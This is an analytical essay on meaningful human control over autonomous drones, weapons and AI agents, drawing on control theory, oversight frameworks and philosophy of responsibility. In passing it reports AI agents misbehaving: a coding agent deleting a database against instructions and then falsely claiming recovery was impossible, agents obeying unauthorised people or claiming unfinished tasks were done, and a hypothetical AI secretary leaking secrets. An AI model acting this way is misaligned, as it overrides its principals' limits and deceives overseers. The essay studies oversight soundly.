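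Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish what its title claims about every good regulator, since it covers only those that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator in a deterministic setting. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable joint states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany it in the set, and these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

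This is a weak sense of having a model, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs are the observer's interpretation. Even a doorstop qualifies, though it has only one state and so its "belief" never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that there is no point in trying to design a regulator without first building a model. If a reliable warning light comes on whenever the drone nears the edge of its square, a supervisor who recalls it each time can be a good regulator of its position without any idea where it would have gone next. But someone did have to establish a bound on the drone's behaviour, namely that it can turn round in time.

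The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s, comes closer to requiring prediction. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of signals must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a steady crosswind adds 1 degree to the drone's tilt at every step. With a and k both equal to 1.2, the simple autopilot leaves a permanent tilt of 1 degree. To remove it, the autopilot can calculate the last push from its measurements and cancel the next one, assuming it will be the same. That assumption is a small model of the wind. If the push oscillated regularly instead, the autopilot would need an internal process that oscillates at the same frequency.

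So perfect regulation requires a forecast of the disturbance, or at least of its pattern. But keeping the tilt within 1 degree required no forecast, and few people would say that a pilot whose aircraft leans by 1 degree has lost control. The model is also in the autopilot, and the supervisor may know nothing about it. The principle doesn't help with gusts that follow no pattern, because there is no generator to copy. Its proofs also need assumptions. According to Virgo and colleagues, the version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) applies only if the controller can observe the whole process, whereas the drone's supervisor sees only what its camera shows her.

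### From autopilots to supervisors

No equation like the one for tilt can cover everything a patrol drone or a software agent might do. Chin and colleagues therefore define control without equations, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when the outcome was not already certain. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery, which no one can reliably win. To have this kind of control, people must be able to set and change goals, sense what is happening, decide and intervene, have enough capacity to counter disturbances, and keep the goals of the parts in line with the goals of the whole.

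Control then depends on the level at which one describes the goal. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock to another field without controlling each sheep at every moment. Similarly, a supervisor could control whether the drone stays clear of the villages without controlling its route. This fits what the tilt example shows about bounds. The definition still includes a statistical prediction, though, because to call a method reliable is to expect it to work most of the time. Chin and colleagues go further. They read the good regulator theorem as requiring a good model of the environment, and argue from this that a decision must account for its future effects as well as its immediate ones. The theorem doesn't prove this, though it may be sensible advice.

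Their account also explains how a feedback loop can fail even when every part works. A microphone in front of its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, louder each time. Institutions can also act too late, just as a patient can get the right antibiotic after the infection has spread.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people work with automation, divided a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. For the drone, planning means choosing the square and the hours, and teaching means entering them along with the type of target. Planning needs a forecast for the full two hours.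 Only monitoring and intervening are feedback during the patrol. Learning is also feedback, but with a delay of at least one patrol, and if the software makes eight mistakes in a hundred patrols, the supervisor may need dozens of patrols to notice a pattern.

Baum and colleagues argue that the more a machine does by itself, the less its supervisor can achieve by monitoring. They imagine a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews the overall pattern once a week, she may discover that the secretary has been giving away details of unpublished work across messages that each looked harmless. They conclude that supervisors have to combine feedback with instructions given beforehand.

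Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, propose variable autonomy as a way to make intervention less all-or-nothing. People can change the machine's level of autonomy while it runs, anywhere from full autonomy to complete remote control, and can do so for some subsystems and not others. The drone's supervisor might take over the choice of targets in a crowded valley and leave the flying to the autopilot. Like Roff and Moyes, Methnani and colleagues insist that a human presence is not enough, and they add that the person may have no influence over the parts that matter. They also accept that machines should sometimes act without a human in the loop, for example when a car brakes to avoid a collision faster than its driver could.

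Variable autonomy lets a drone's supervisor take control when her predictions of its behaviour become less reliable, so she does not have to predict as far ahead. But she has to notice when her predictions are getting worse. She may be too late if she waits until the drone has misidentified a lorry, and if she takes over at every doubt, she ends up flying it by hand.

### When to take over

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who can hand a project to an AI agent and later take it back, with a penalty for each switch. The model assumes that errors come in clusters, because an agent that has made a mistake then uses it as a premise. In one log the researchers examined, a coding agent tried to open a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step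 was missing from code it had already inspected.

They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.5 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 2 an hour, with the increase halving every 15 minutes. Just after an isolated error the rate is 2.5 an hour, and an hour later it has fallen to about 0.6. Each error directly causes about 0.72 more on average, so one error leads to 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 errors in total, including itself. A supervisor who knew these figures would have good reason to watch closely for half an hour after an error and then watch less closely.

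Yan and colleagues tested whether the history of errors helps to predict new ones. They fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Models that used the history predicted the timing of incidents better than models that didn't, by 10.0 units of log score (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). The history also helped on a second set of 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures. Yan and colleagues describe the comparisons as exploratory and their error labels as provisional. In simulations, a policy that learned from incident history when to take over and how much to check did better than permanent human direction, permanent autonomy, or a similar policy without the history.

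The supervisor in this model predicts how likely errors are in the near future, rather than any particular action, and adjusts her level of supervision accordingly. But the model assumes that she learns of each error promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let errors accumulate before she takes over, and might make continuous supervision more valuable, but they leave delays out of their analysis. Their result is therefore least secure when she learns of errors late, which is also when feedback is weakest, as the tilt example shows.

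### Acts that cannot be undone

Feedback corrects an error at the next step, so it can't help if the error ends the process. Suppose the drone crashes if it ever tilts by more than 5 degrees. With a = 1.2 and D = 1, the worst-case error is 3.64 degrees with a delay of two steps and 5.37 degrees with a delay of three. A supervisor with a perfect model can therefore recover from any series of gusts when the delay is two steps, but when it is three, the drone may crash before she learns that anything is wrong, and no later value of u(t) can undo the crash. When some errors are irreversible, she needs to know in advance that the process will avoid them, and she can't learn this from feedback after the fact.

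A supervisor can correct a drone's course as often as she likes before it fires, but she can't undo a missile strike, even if she sees it without delay. If the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and nobody can divert it, someone must predict who will be near the target in 20 seconds. This is a prediction about one particular act, and nothing in the tilt example can replace it. Non-violent acts can be irreversible too. In Baum and colleagues' secretary example, nobody can take back a secret once a journalist has read it.

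A defender of feedback might reply that after a wrong strike the officer can ground the drone and have its software corrected, and so reduce the number of wrong strikes over the year. This gives her control over how often mistakes happen but, as with the army's mines, not over whom they kill.

A more promising approach is to change the machine so that fewer of its actions are irreversible. Yan and colleagues recall that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a working database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A deletion can be undone if someone has kept a copy, and an engineer can arrange that before the agent starts. But a supervisor who relied on the agent's report would not have tried to recover the data, so supervisors also need information that doesn't depend on the system they are correcting.

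A missile strike can't be undone, but engineers can make a drone mark its target and wait for an operator's consent before firing. Marking the target is reversible, so the operator can still prevent the strike. However, the target vehicle may drive away during the delay, and a defence against incoming missiles may have no time to wait. Stopping a system can also cause harm. A surgical robot that halts halfway through a cut may injure the patient, so whoever installs a stop button must predict what stopping will do.

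Most of what the patrol drone does is reversible. It can turn back, search the same field twice, or look again at an unclear shape, and the supervisor can rely on feedback for all of this. But when the drone is about to fire, she needs to predict the particular outcome. If the radio link is down at that moment, she can neither make that prediction nor act on it. Unless the drone is set to hold its fire in that case, the only human prediction behind the strike is the one the officer made before launch.

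## The view that limits set in advance are enough

On the view that limits set in advance are enough, the officer controls the drone because she chose the square and the two hours of its patrol, the type of vehicle it may attack and the number of missiles before the radio link failed. On this view, it doesn't matter that she can't predict which way the drone will turn or which vehicle it will attack, because she relies on these limits rather than on exact predictions.

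### Control without live supervision

Wood defends this view for weapons, beginning with some that armies already use. Anti-missile systems, and the devices that shoot down rockets aimed at an armoured vehicle, often work with no human in or on the loop. If control required a human decision about each attack, nobody would control them. The same would be true of a shell that releases several warheads over an area, if each impact counts as an attack, because the gunners can't foresee exactly what will be underneath when it opens. Wood concludes that control doesn't require a decision about each attack. His critics can make exceptions for such weapons, as Wallach does for missile defences, so the examples show only that some weapons can do without live supervision.

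Wood is concerned with who sets the rules. He borrows from Sean Welsh a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Someone outside the firing loop may still be in the policy loop, and can narrow what the weapon might do. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits depend on choosing the right place and time.

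Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A deployer who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be deployed. She can also set its targeting parameters, the tests that an object must pass before the weapon attacks it. She might require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence needed for an attack, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never attack. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might switch off the vibration sensor because the weapon might otherwise find no targets.

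Requiring sensors to agree helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the radar mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks and the microphone mistakes 5%. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of them. But a bulldozer is big, loud and heavy, so it is likely to fool the radar, the microphone and the vibration sensor together. Keeping the weapon away from bulldozers gives more protection, but the deployer has to know where the bulldozers will be to do that.

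### Extending one's will or handing it over

Wood distinguishes "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems. A machine extends its user's will if the user decides what he wants and knows how to use the machine to achieve it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do this, each armoured vehicle it attacks is one he wanted to destroy. If he knows that the weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and takes precautions, Wood holds that he controls it even when it makes that mistake. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

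People hand over their will when they defer to a machine's judgment. Wood's main example is AI software that recommends targets. Officers may come to trust its recommendations more than their own judgment, and seeing a recommendation first affects how they think about the case. According to Wood, an officer who simply accepts the recommendations controls nothing, even though she makes the final decision on every strike. So a person who approves every attack may have less control than one who launches a weapon and can't intervene afterwards.

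This distinction depends on how people use a machine as well as on what kind it is. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision-support software helps an officer to judge or replaces her judgement. If a planning program proposed the square, the hours and the type of target, and the patrol drone's officer accepted them without thinking, she could hand over her will before the launch.

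Wood's claim assumes that deployers act in good faith and excludes weapons that learn in the field, and he says that he isn't necessarily recommending off-the-loop weapons. He also requires users to be competent, which means knowing a system well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about" and knowing how to set limits that narrow those outcomes. This condition requires some prediction. The officer must foresee the range of likely results for the whole patrol, though she doesn't have to name the vehicle, and the weak reading of the demand for prediction requires the same.

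### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure for setting such limits responsibly when machines work too fast or too slowly for human attention. A program that defends a network against cyber attacks may act before anyone can react, while an underwater vehicle may travel for so long that its supervisor's attention wanders. Devitt wants commanders to rehearse with simulations that slow the fast machine down and speed the slow one up, and then record what they authorise in an "advance control directive".

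The model is the advance care directive used in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Devitt's military version describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it will work in, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It separates the functions the manufacturer answers for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and records for later review.

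Devitt adds that commanders are responsible for what a machine fails to do. She asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat with Australian citizens on board if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. Sailing on would break no limit on where the vessel may go or what it may attack, so a directive that only forbids actions would not address the problem.

The value of a directive, like that of medical consent, depends on what the person giving it has been told. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only some of the relevant facts does not act autonomously enough to be morally responsible. If the drone's designers know that it mistakes lorries carrying poles for armoured vehicles and don't tell the officer, her signature doesn't make her responsible for the Thursday strike.

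Devitt acknowledges that the medical version has a poor record. She cites Morrison, who wrote in 2020 that advance care directives are "clear, simple, and wrong", and reports that a wealth of evidence fails to link them to important outcomes. Patients' conditions change rapidly, and conversations beforehand seldom go deep enough to cover what may happen. She replies that people can limit a machine to certain functions, and that it can't change its mind about the agreement. This only partly answers the problem, because a commander's circumstances may change as fast as a patient's. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

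Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defence against cyber attacks. She thinks that unintended harm is less likely in these cases and that the surroundings are more certain. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy legal and ethical concerns.

### An agenda for software agents

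Baum and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents, though they don't claim that limits are enough on their own. In what they call anticipatory oversight, the principal (the person delegating the work) writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a human. These conditions, such as uncertainty above some threshold, bring back live supervision at points the principal chose beforehand.

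The values are included because a list of forbidden acts would not prevent a harmful pattern made up of permissible ones. In their example, a researcher's AI secretary declines each meeting for a good reason, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it declines their requests disproportionately often, and the researcher neglects a duty that she takes seriously.

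Nobody could write down every such commitment at the first attempt, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle of three phases. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda. At runtime, the agent acts under it. In the inspection phase, the principal looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the agenda. The researcher may discover only at inspection how much she cares about the students. Anticipatory oversight therefore includes feedback from one round to the next, but that feedback comes too late when an error is irreversible.

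The agenda also needs something to make the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list training that makes the agent responsive to reasons, restrictions within its software, and barriers outside it, such as limits on its network access. They distinguish four kinds of failure, which fall to different people to answer for:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something that the principal's role required | The principal |
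| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form that the agent can use | The provider of the system |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act in line with the agenda | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks the agent's record against the agenda | The principal if she was careless, the provider if the record is unreadable |

A harm may also occur when none of these has gone wrong. For such cases Baum and colleagues adopt "strict moral answerability", which one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. Someone who is answerable owes the people affected an account of their reasons, which is different from being to blame. Answerability is strict if it holds even when nobody was at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and that they had no opportunity to avoid an unforeseeable harm. Kiener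 replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against harms of that type.

In the drone case, strict answerability fills a gap in Kwik's account. An officer who took every reasonable care, but whose drone killed a family in a way nobody had foreseen, would still owe the survivors an explanation, though it might clear her of blame. To owe it, she needed to foresee only the type of harm. But being answerable for the deaths doesn't mean that she effectively controlled what happened. Baum and colleagues themselves say that delegating to a busy agent means giving up control over the particular message that does the damage.

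Baum and colleagues also consider the charge that their scheme creates an illusion of control, since an organisation can produce agendas, inspection records and revisions without influencing what its agents do. They reply that the scheme makes such a pretence easier to detect, because an agenda sets out reasons rather than boxes to tick, inspectors have to look at patterns over many actions, and the principal remains answerable however good the paperwork is. They concede that the illusion is still possible. They want people to defer high-risk uses of an agent until it meets their conditions, and they think the record of current agents suggests that these agents don't yet do so.

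### Limits that engineers can calculate

The limits that engineers use are often narrower than an agenda, but easier to test. One is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a driverless shuttle, it might be one district, in daylight, on dry roads, at no more than 40 km/h. The domain marks out where the evidence from testing applies, but does not guarantee how the shuttle will drive. Even the marking out is reliable only if the domain covers every condition that matters, and a list that mentions rain and darkness may omit low sun flickering through trees. The shuttle or its supervisor must also notice when conditions leave the domain, and a safe response must be available, such as pulling over when fog sets in.

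A geofence is a software boundary that a drone compares with its own estimated position. The drone can't stop instantly, so it has to begin turning before it reaches the boundary. Suppose it flies at 20 metres per second, takes one second to react, turns in a circle of radius 70 metres, and knows its position to within 10 metres. In still air it must begin its turn 20 + 70 + 10 = 100 metres from the boundary. If a wind of 10 metres per second is blowing it outwards, it drifts while it reacts and turns, and the distance rises to about 174 metres. If that wind exceeds 20 metres per second, the drone can't fly back against it, so no distance is enough. The guarantee that the drone will stay inside therefore depends on a forecast of the strongest wind, as well as a reliable position estimate and a working engine.

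The calculation for the fence is a simple case of a general method that computes a system's reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, starting from any permitted state and meeting any disturbance the model allows. If no reachable set includes a forbidden state, the system can't get into one, provided the model is right. Exact sets are often too hard to compute, so engineers compute larger ones that are certain to contain them. Using the larger sets may lead engineers to reject a safe design, but not to approve an unsafe one.

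Reachable sets also allow people to use a controller whose behaviour they can't predict. Say the drone's main autopilot is a neural network that usually flies well but that nobody can verify. Engineers can add a simple autopilot that they have verified, and a monitor that switches to it when necessary. In the earlier equation for the drone's tilt,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

let a = 1.2, let gusts add at most 1 degree per step, and let neither autopilot correct by more than 1.8 degrees per step. The drone crashes if it tilts by more than 5 degrees. From a tilt of x degrees, the strongest correction by the simple autopilot leaves a tilt of at most

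1.2x − 1.8 + 1

This is no greater than x as long as x is 4 or less, so the simple autopilot can keep the drone within 4 degrees of level if it takes over at a tilt of 4 degrees or less. If it takes over at a larger tilt, a run of bad gusts could make the tilt grow until the drone crashes.

The monitor accepts a command u from the neural network only if |1.2x + u| + 1 ≤ 4. At a tilt of 3 degrees, it accepts a correction of −1, because the next tilt can't exceed 3.6 degrees. It rejects a command of +0.5, which could lead to a tilt of 5.1 degrees. The simple autopilot then takes over and brings the tilt to 2.8 degrees or less. If the drone starts within 4 degrees of level, it stays there whatever the neural network does.

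This is the best evidence that limits can replace prediction, since nobody has to know anything about how the network will behave. But the proof depends on a correct value of a, accurate tilt measurements, a monitor that works in time, and a bound on the gusts. If gusts can add 2 degrees per step, the simple autopilot can't be guaranteed to prevent a crash, even from a starting tilt of zero.

All these methods use quantities that a machine can measure, such as position, speed and tilt. Engineers could also build a monitor that blocks the missiles unless the recognition software is 95% confident of its target. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it has detected only cardboard wheels, which the enemy put there to fool it. The monitor would work as designed and let the drone fire. Keeping a machine within a limit on its confidence therefore doesn't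 guarantee that no civilian will be hurt.

### What enters the area

Even a drone that never leaves its square may harm people whom the officer did not expect to be there. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this objection to what they call "boxed autonomy" in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They argue that a commander must be confident that the battlefield matches her picture of it in every relevant respect, and that she has less reason to be confident when the scene is cluttered or changes quickly. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. In that time the enemy may move a mobile radar from empty land to the side of a school. An attack on the radar would then endanger the school, even though it met the limits on target type, area and time.

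When the limits on area and time are very tight, even a bad forecast does little harm. Suppose that civilian vehicles the software would mistake for targets appear at random, on average once per square kilometre every hundred hours. The officer should then expect two in her 100 square kilometres during her two-hour patrol. If a missile instead searches a box 500 m on each side for one minute, such a vehicle will appear in about one launch in 24,000. Now suppose that people are fleeing a nearby battle, and these vehicles are a hundred times as common as the officer thought. She should expect 200 during her patrol, but one will appear in the missile's box in only about one launch in 240.

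Amoroso and Tamburrini think limits set in advance can be enough on their own if they are so strict that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a human. Someone who fires several missiles at one identified line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles determine which of them hits which tank. They doubt that a human has chosen the targets when the British Brimstone missile searches a bounded area by itself, though they call this a borderline case. An earlier version of Brimstone that could work only in this way didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

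As a general rule, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to choose every target, either unaided or from options a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. For example, a supervisor with a veto might be enough for defence against incoming missiles. If people had already selected a target during planning, the operator would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. The patrol drone, which looks for its own targets in a valley where people live, would not qualify for either exception.

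Wood, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, thinks that limits can sometimes secure control, but they disagree about who should decide when. Wood leaves the decision to a competent deployer, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to make it beforehand and forbid any use they haven't agreed on, because the behaviour of autonomous weapons is uncertain. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule is safer if deployers tend to overestimate how well they can predict a weapon's behaviour, but it would rule out some uses that a careful deployer could justify.

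### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the investigators believe that operators sent the drone towards the general area of the petrol station, and that it then chose its own target, most likely some propane tanks. They found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no communication antennas, which first led Ukrainian commanders to suspect that no human was guiding the drone.

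ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a Czech report on the same investigation, adds that the drone was aiming at fuel tanks but hit a nearby building. It also says that the Russians had not encrypted the computer, and that investigators found it had been trained to recognise civilian targets, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said more cautiously that the use of autonomous AI in this attack "would be" the first documented case of such a Russian drone causing civilian casualties.

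If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was off the loop, but people had fixed roughly where it would strike and what it would look for. The operators may well have controlled it by Wood's test, since they could foresee that an attack near a petrol station in a city might kill civilians. That does not excuse them. Wood assumes that deployers are trying to obey the law, and limits don't protect civilians from operators who choose civilian targets. The strike also supports the objection to boxed autonomy. If the drone missed the tanks and hit a building, the operators could have forecast its target correctly and still not known what it would destroy, and they could not correct it without a radio link.

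### Whether the system keeps to its limits

A limit is also useless if the system doesn't keep to it. If a company's internal tests showed that its new AI agent didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure and want the company to keep the agent off high-risk work until it met their conditions. They cite a 2026 experiment by Shapira and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, which found eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

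An instruction is a weaker limit than a physical barrier. A patrol drone that carries only two missiles can't fire a third, but an AI agent that has been told not to delete a database may still delete it if it has the password. Taking away the password gives better protection, unless the agent can find another way in. A principal who relies on an instruction has to predict that the agent will obey it, while one who relies on a barrier only has to predict that the agent can't get past it. Engineers can often test a barrier without knowing what the agent will try, but the more capable the agent is, the harder it is to be sure they have thought of every way around it.

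### Controlling a process or its outcome

Wood replies to such objections that nobody fully controls outcomes. People control only the actions they take and the processes they set in motion. A soldier can't predict where each fragment of a grenade will go, and a gust of wind may carry a bullet off course, yet we don't conclude that soldiers have no control over grenades and rifles. Wood thinks that someone who deploys a weapon whose effects are too unpredictable may be breaking the rule that protects civilians from indiscriminate attack, but hasn't lost control.

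Like the objection that nothing is perfectly predictable, this reply refutes only a demand for certainty. Wood also says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control negligently. People who demand human control of weapons are worried about what those weapons hit, so they would not be reassured if the officer controlled her drone only as this man controls his gun. Wood can offer them more because he also requires competence, meaning that a user must reasonably foresee the outcomes. The officer meets this requirement if she knows what the drone may mistake for a target, who is likely to be in the square, and how much these facts may change in two hours.

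Wood accepts that deployers need to take more precautions as the distance and time between release and impact increase. The soldier has to foresee very little because the grenade explodes within seconds. But the officer can't set sensible limits on the drone without some idea of what it will encounter over two hours.

Her limits also can't account for a change she didn't foresee. An hour into the patrol, the crew of an armoured vehicle may climb out and wave a white sheet. The vehicle is still in the square, it is the right type, and the two hours aren't up. Unless someone has given the drone a rule about surrender and the means to recognise it, the drone may fire at them without breaking any of the officer's limits.

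## The view that control depends on human reasons and responsibility

When the crew wave the white sheet, the officer has strong reason to want the drone to hold its fire. If it fires anyway, some philosophers would say that she has lost control of it, even though it has stayed within all the limits she set. They think control depends on whether a machine's behaviour changes as the human reasons for and against that behaviour change, and on whether somebody understands the machine well enough to take responsibility for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out the version of this view that several later writers have built on.

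### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of human moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In that theory, a person must have "guidance control" over an action to be morally responsible for it, and this requires two things. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a fairly wide range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. An agoraphobic who knows that he should go out and help someone in the street, but can't make himself leave the house, lacks this kind of control. Second, the process must be the person's own. She must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them, and she must have proper evidence for both beliefs. A brainwashed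 person may respond well to reasons but does not meet this second condition, because the reasons are the brainwasher's.

A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't predict how it will land, but she is still responsible for the result, because she knew she was leaving the matter to chance and she can't blame the coin. So someone can be responsible for a process without being able to predict its outcome, provided she knows what kind of process it is.

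Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. In the patrol case, this process includes the officer, the supervisor, the image software and the drone. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to such processes, call them tracking and tracing, and hold that meaningful human control requires both.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Nadal, switches off the television, and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. In fact, rain has interrupted play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer's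 justified belief is also true. But the viewer doesn't know that Federer is champion, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

Tracking applies this test to behaviour. The drone tracks the officer's reasons about surrender if two conditional statements are true:

- If the crew of an armoured vehicle were surrendering, the drone would not attack it.
- If they were still fighting, it would.

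The drone must therefore detect the relevant fact and then act as the reasons require. It may fail to detect the fact even if it does well in tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example, much like Kwik's story of the tanks, of a program that seems to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies but is really detecting snow. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it doesn't track the difference between the two animals.

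An unsophisticated system can also meet the condition. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if road builders give such cars their own lane, because the car then never encounters cyclists.

Nobody could predict what the drone will do this afternoon from either statement about surrender, because neither specifies whether a crew will surrender. The drone could track every relevant reason even if nobody could predict where it would go or which vehicle it would attack.

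The reasons may belong to designers, programmers or legislators instead of the officer, and they may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is to blame for the attack. They regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

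### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The model case is a drunk driver who causes a crash. She is in no state to make a responsible decision when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, which she made knowing that she would drive and that this was dangerous. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility for the crash would not trace back to her. To be responsible, she needed to foresee only that she might cause a crash, not where it would happen or who the victim would be.

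With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to several people. In an emergency, an airline pilot normally defers to a system that steers the aircraft away from a collision. If he could have checked beforehand whether the system would let him do what he should, but didn't, he may be responsible for an accident in which he had no time to act. If he did check, the designers or the inspectors he relied on may be responsible.

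The condition can fail even when no one misuses the system. The programmers may understand its weaknesses but think the decision to use it belongs to the commanders. The commanders may accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the system because they have had too little training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody controls the system then, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The drone's designers and the officer are in this position if nobody tells her about the lorries with poles.

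### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the idea of tracking for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or a computer can drive. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, an article on devices that turn brain signals into speech, summarises their example, in which a driver steers in order to overtake, and overtakes in order to get home. She also chooses a place where overtaking is legal and safe, which reflects her society's norms and values. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes the resulting scale, on which intentions are nearest to the vehicle's behaviour, followed by plans, norms and values. Reasons nearer to the behaviour tend to be simpler and closer to it in time.

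A car can track distant reasons even if nobody can predict its next manoeuvre. If it takes the driver home safely and lawfully, it tracks her plan, regardless of which lorries it overtakes on the way. But near and distant reasons may conflict. If she wants to overtake on a blind bend and the car prevents it, the car tracks the traffic rules instead of her intention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would approve, since they want automated cars to obey the rules society has set rather than a driver's personal interpretation of them.

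*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* infers that an engineer who wrote the car's software, or a policymaker who regulated its use, may control it and so be partly responsible for what it does. For example, if parliament had set a different speed limit, the car would have driven at a different speed. But a legislator cannot intervene when a car is speeding towards a school. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* acknowledges that this theory differs from engineering, where control is a causal relation between a controller and the thing controlled. In the theory, control depends mainly on how far the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons, which is a matter of degree.

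### From philosophy to design

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that designers can work on. Each of them leaves people with something to anticipate:

| Property | What it requires | What people must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | People state where the system can work and where it ought to work, and it stays within those boundaries | The morally difficult situations it may meet |
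| Compatible representations | Humans and machine have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Roughly how the machine will behave |
| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability to control the system | That the system is about to leave its domain |
| Links to responsible people | It is possible to connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they would answer for them | The moral effects their decisions may have |

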